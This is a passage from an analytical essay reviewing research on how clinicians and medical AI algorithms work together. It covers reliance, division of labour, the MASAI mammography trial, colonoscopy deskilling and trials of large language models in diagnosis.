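Institutional explanations can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a program from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think adopting it was arguably no riskier than the alternatives at the time. They think it was wrong to still be using it without an independent test eight months later, when the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had all changed.

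They also describe a cancer patient whom staff pressed to have another round of chemotherapy because a program predicted that this would make a recurrence less likely. The staff could not tell her how the developers had trained the program, which cancers it handled best or when anyone had last evaluated it. She had reason to hesitate, since the treatment had been gruelling. With an institutional explanation, the staff could have told her how far to trust the prediction, and she could have weighed the predicted benefit against the suffering another round would cause.

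This kind of explanation works best for groups of patients. A doctor can learn from it that a skin classifier is less reliable on darker skin, but not which of two dark-skinned patients the classifier has misdiagnosed. For that, she still needs a good measure of uncertainty or a reason she can check.

### Dividing the work

So far, clinician and algorithm have answered the same question about the same patient. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), Grote and Geoff Keeling write that researchers have mostly understood collaboration in this way, as agreement or disagreement between peers. Their examples include the 2020 paper by Grote and Berens and *How competitors become collaborators*. The description fits the 2020 paper closely, but it fits the later article less obviously, since that article's abstract is about overreliance in general.

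Grote and Keeling contrast this "peer model" with two others. In the triage model, an algorithm screens patients and refers some of them to a specialist. This saves time where specialists are scarce, but a patient whom the algorithm wrongly clears may never see a specialist, and the specialist may too readily confirm the algorithm's finding in referred patients. In the auditing model, the clinician makes her diagnosis first, so she cannot anchor on the algorithm's advice. The algorithm raises a warning only if her diagnosis is not on its list of plausible ones. It could also show her which groups of patients she tends to misdiagnose, though Grote and Keeling warn that such supervision can become paternalistic and undermine her authority.

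Each model requires a different adjustment from clinicians. A specialist in a triage system has to examine referred patients with an open mind, while a doctor under audit has to accept a machine checking her work. Grote and Keeling propose a division-of-labour standard for choosing between the models, under which hospitals should divide tasks so that no other division would produce better results. Those results include patients' health, their satisfaction and fairness between groups. Clinicians would then have more time for tasks only they can do, such as making sure a patient understands a treatment before consenting to it.

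Grote and Keeling apply the standard to an algorithm that estimates knee pain from X-rays. Doctors' usual grading scale, which researchers developed in a white British population in the 1960s, misses much of the pain that Black patients report. Suppose the clinician is right about 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and the algorithm is right about 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. Grote and Keeling expect averaging the two judgements to give 80% accuracy for both groups. Sending Black patients to the algorithm and white patients to the clinician would give 90%, but they reject this as degrading. They suggest instead that both assess every X-ray, and that the clinician defer when her confidence is low and the algorithm's is high. If both are well calibrated, accuracy should again be about 90%.

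But averaging would do just as well under the same assumption. When the two disagree about a Black patient, a well-calibrated clinician gives her own answer a probability of 0.7 and the algorithm gives the opposite answer 0.9. The algorithm's answer averages 0.6 and hers 0.4, so the pair follows the algorithm and is right 90% of the time. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from calibration, and the clinician's confidence has to be as well calibrated as the algorithm's. Few doctors get regular figures on how often they are right when they feel 70% sure, so hospitals would have to start collecting them.

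Grote and Keeling themselves point out another drawback of deferring case by case. A clinician who leaves the diagnosis of most Black patients to the algorithm has little reason to correct her own bias. They suggest also using the algorithm to teach her, with a heatmap to direct her attention, and having her continue to diagnose some Black patients herself under supervision. Until she improves, those patients may get a less accurate diagnosis than the algorithm would have given them, unless the supervisor catches her mistakes.

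## Do clinicians and algorithms do better together?

In *How competitors become collaborators*, Grote and Berens focus mainly on doctors who follow an algorithm when it is wrong. Susanne Gaube, who led the chest X-ray experiment on wrong advice, has since studied the opposite mistake, rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is right. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. They judged every case in three separate sessions, once without advice, once with an algorithm's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice reduced their accuracy more than following incorrect advice did, and was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations made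 them more likely to accept correct advice, and helped most in the harder cases where there was a bleed.

This is compatible with the X-ray experiment, because an accurate algorithm gives doctors far more right answers to reject than wrong answers to accept. Suppose an algorithm is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor rejects a tenth of its right answers and accepts half of its wrong ones. She makes 9 mistakes through underreliance and 5 through overreliance, even though she errs at a much higher rate when the advice is wrong. If the algorithm were right about only 70 patients, she would make 7 mistakes through underreliance and 15 through overreliance at the same rates.

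The emphasis on overreliance makes most sense when an algorithm is often wrong or nobody knows how accurate it is in a given hospital. Efforts to make doctors more suspicious of a good algorithm could easily lead them to reject correct answers. The head-scan study also supports giving doctors explanations, but for a different reason from the one Grote stressed. He wanted explanations to expose an algorithm's errors, whereas in this study they mostly seem to have helped doctors accept correct answers.

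Other studies have found similar results. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart tracings. The participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the algorithm's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Diagnosing first may keep doctors from anchoring on the algorithm's answer, but it could also leave them attached to their own.

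In the experiment behind *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists gave the algorithm's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the scan, and the radiologist and the algorithm each then put it at 80%. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be about 94% (odds of 16 to 1). But they looked at the same scan, and if the algorithm picked up nothing the radiologist had missed, the probability is still 80%.

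### Better than whom?

Researchers can compare a clinician and an algorithm working together with the clinician alone, the algorithm alone, or whichever of the two performs better alone, but only the last comparison tests complementarity.

Much of the medical evidence only compares clinicians with and without an algorithm's help. Xue, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Unassisted Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics*, pooled 25 studies. With an algorithm's help, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 83% to 88% and their specificity from 86% to 88%. That is a real improvement, but it would also have occurred if clinicians had simply moved towards the answers of a better algorithm.

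In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used 106 experiments from medicine and other fields to compare human-AI pairs with people alone and with the better of the two partners alone. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23).

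The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, clinicians will benefit patients most by checking algorithms that perform worse than they do, but hospitals have the least reason to buy those algorithms.

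Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well the pairs did. This is evidence against the idea that adding a heatmap or a percentage will fix overreliance. It is weaker evidence against Grote and Berens, because the average combines good and bad explanations, and their complaint was about overconfident scores. The participants also included students and online crowdworkers, not just doctors, and the results varied enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should pay more attention to dividing the work, but only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those showed a small gain (0.22) that could easily be due to chance.

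### A readable model in the hands of ophthalmologists

Berens and his colleagues have tested the kind of model that Grote hoped would help. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues trained a sparse BagNet, a variant of the patch-based hybrid that learns to use only a few patches as evidence. They asked six ophthalmologists, three of them also authors, to look for early diabetic retinopathy in sets of 60 photographs. They chose the photographs so that the model classified exactly 75% of them correctly.

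The ophthalmologists alone were right 61.1% of the time. They reached 75.8% with the model's diagnosis and confidence, and 78.6% with boxes around the most suspicious patches. The model's help clearly improved their accuracy, but it is unclear whether they did better than the model alone, because the 95% confidence interval for the last figure (74.1% to 82.5%) includes the model's 75%.

For mild disease, the hardest category, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 61.7% with the diagnosis and to 73.3% with the boxes. Only the boxes gave a significant improvement over no help, although the two forms of help did not differ significantly. Ophthalmologists were also faster with the boxes, taking 11.7 seconds per image, compared with 15.2 seconds alone and 15.9 seconds with only the diagnosis and confidence.

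Djoumessi and colleagues then separated the cases the model got right from those it got wrong. When the model was right, the ophthalmologists were more accurate with the boxes than with the diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, the boxes made no detectable difference to accuracy, though the ophthalmologists still decided faster with them. The boxes therefore seem to have worked by reducing under-reliance, as the annotations did in the head-scan study, and there is no sign that they helped the ophthalmologists spot the model's errors. It is encouraging that wrong advice did not measurably harm accuracy, but with six readers and 15 wrong answers each, the comparison had 90 judgements per condition and could have missed a moderate effect.

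One reason may be that the model's mistakes were often reasonable. Two clinicians looked at 30 healthy images that the model had confidently classified as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, so a doctor would have little reason to suspect a mistake, even though the abnormalities were too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

### Trials with patients

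The most impressive results come from MASAI, a Swedish trial that changed how a whole screening programme used its radiologists. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this usual arrangement or to a new one, in which an algorithm marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the new arrangement detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

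Detecting more cancers is less useful if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), therefore counted cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the algorithm and 1.76 without it. This difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the algorithm and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

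MASAI is much better evidence that an algorithm can help patients than any of the laboratory studies. But no group of women had their images read by the algorithm alone, so the trial cannot show complementarity. It also cannot separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest images. Its design is closest to the triage model that Grote and Keeling described, except that at least one radiologist still read every image.

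In colonoscopy, the algorithm cannot work alone because a doctor has to steer the camera. The software analyses the video and marks possible polyps. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without. At Zhou's hospital, however, it was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it. The detection rate is also only an indirect measure of cancer prevention. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026).

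### What happens to the doctor's own skill

All these comparisons take the clinician's unaided ability as fixed. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou reviews, suggests that working with an algorithm may reduce that ability. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the change and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

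Grote worried that novices would never acquire the skill, but the 19 doctors were experts who may have lost some of theirs within months. They had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Zhou gives good reasons for caution. The study was observational, the patients before and after differed, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That difference should if anything have raised the detection rate, so it makes the result harder to dismiss. But the doctors may have been less careful in examinations without the software's help, which would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill.

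The evidence so far is inconsistent on whether using AI in colonoscopy makes doctors more or less skilled. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a prospective study by researchers in Norway, who measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions one prospective trial in which doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

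If the loss is real, it also affects the other results. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether some trials have overstated the software's benefit because doctors in the unaided group were already used to having it. Clinicians with the software would then look better than clinicians without it partly because the second group had become worse at working alone.

### When the algorithm can argue

In 2020 Grote and Berens thought a clinician could not yet debate a case with an algorithm, but large language models now make this possible. In *A paradigm shift?*, Grote and Berens (2024) argue that the main problems in medical ethics from the older debate, including trust, transparency, responsibility and fairness, remain but become more complex with these models. They also warn that language models are hard to evaluate clinically, and that corporate interests threaten the reproducibility of studies about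 them.

The first randomised trial of such a system for diagnosis was disappointing. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

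Every surviving transcript showed that the doctors had used the system. But 16 of the 25 had previously used language models less than once a month, if at all, and Goh and colleagues suspect that they did not know how to prompt it well. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts before testing GPT-4 alone. The scoring may also have favoured a system that readily writes out evidence for and against every option. Clinicians had already collected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the 92% is weak evidence of the gap today.

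In another randomised trial, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Such a system can evidently help doctors, at least on some tasks.

Whether clinicians and algorithms benefit from exchanging reasons is a separate question. Hanhart and Zohar argue that an algorithm, unlike a colleague, can't be questioned or held responsible. A language model can answer questions, which weakens the first part of this objection. But it bears no responsibility for its answers, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the diagnosis.

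Hanhart and Zohar also describe an ethnographic study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital, who used algorithms that often disagreed with them. The radiologists worked through the disagreements in only one department. In the other two, they accepted or dismissed the output without engaging with it. The department that worked through them read chest scans, and its radiologists could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. A single X-ray of a hand offered almost nothing to check. So a conversation with a language model is likely to help most when it gives the doctor something specific to go back and check in the patient or the scan. Goh and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the system could point out findings that don't fit a diagnosis.

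A system that is merely persuasive can still improve results, but only up to the algorithm's own accuracy. Of the 100 patients, only the algorithm is right about 15 and only the clinician about 10. If the clinician accepts the algorithm's answer in a share a of those 15 cases and a share b of those 10, the pair gets 80 + 15a − 10b cases right. If the algorithm is equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong, a and b are the same, and the total is 80 + 5a. Making it more persuasive then raises the pair's score from the clinician's 80 to at most the algorithm's 85. If the clinician instead accepts its answer in 90% of the 15 cases and 40% of the 10, the pair gets 89.5.

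A trial that compares doctors with and without a language model therefore cannot distinguish real argument from persuasion, since both can raise the score. Researchers would have to include cases in which the model is wrong and see whether doctors resist it more often. The evidence so far is not reassuring, as Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

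### Fewer mistakes left to catch

More accurate algorithms make complementarity harder to achieve. Suppose a clinician correctly diagnoses 800 of 1,000 patients, there are two possible diagnoses, and her errors are independent of the algorithm's. Suppose also that she overrides the algorithm in half of the cases where only she is right. The last column of the table shows how many of the algorithm's correct diagnoses she can reject before the pair does worse than the algorithm alone.

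| Algorithm is right about | Only clinician right | Only algorithm right | Right answers she can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 120 | 170 | 60 (35%) |
| 950 | 40 | 190 | 20 (11%) |
| 990 | 8 | 198 | 4 (2%) |

The clinician disagrees with the best of these algorithms 206 times and is right in only 8 of those cases. To do better than the algorithm alone, she has to override it in some of those 8 cases and defer to it in nearly all the others. If the same cases are difficult for both, she is right in fewer than 8.

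A doctor also has less reason to keep checking an algorithm that is usually right. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it may become harder and more expensive for organisations. A doctor who has checked hundreds of correct answers in a row will find it hard to check the next one carefully.

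Clinicians are most likely to improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, contextual information improved radiologists' performance, but the algorithm's predictions did not always do so. The clinicians' advantage will shrink if algorithms get the same records, though doctors can still ask patients for information that hasn't been recorded.

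An algorithm can also be much less accurate in practice than its developers expected. Hanhart and Zohar cite an independent test of a sepsis program that hundreds of American hospitals were using. The program failed to flag 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Doctors who waited for its warning would have missed those patients, so under-reliance on such a program is a minor concern.
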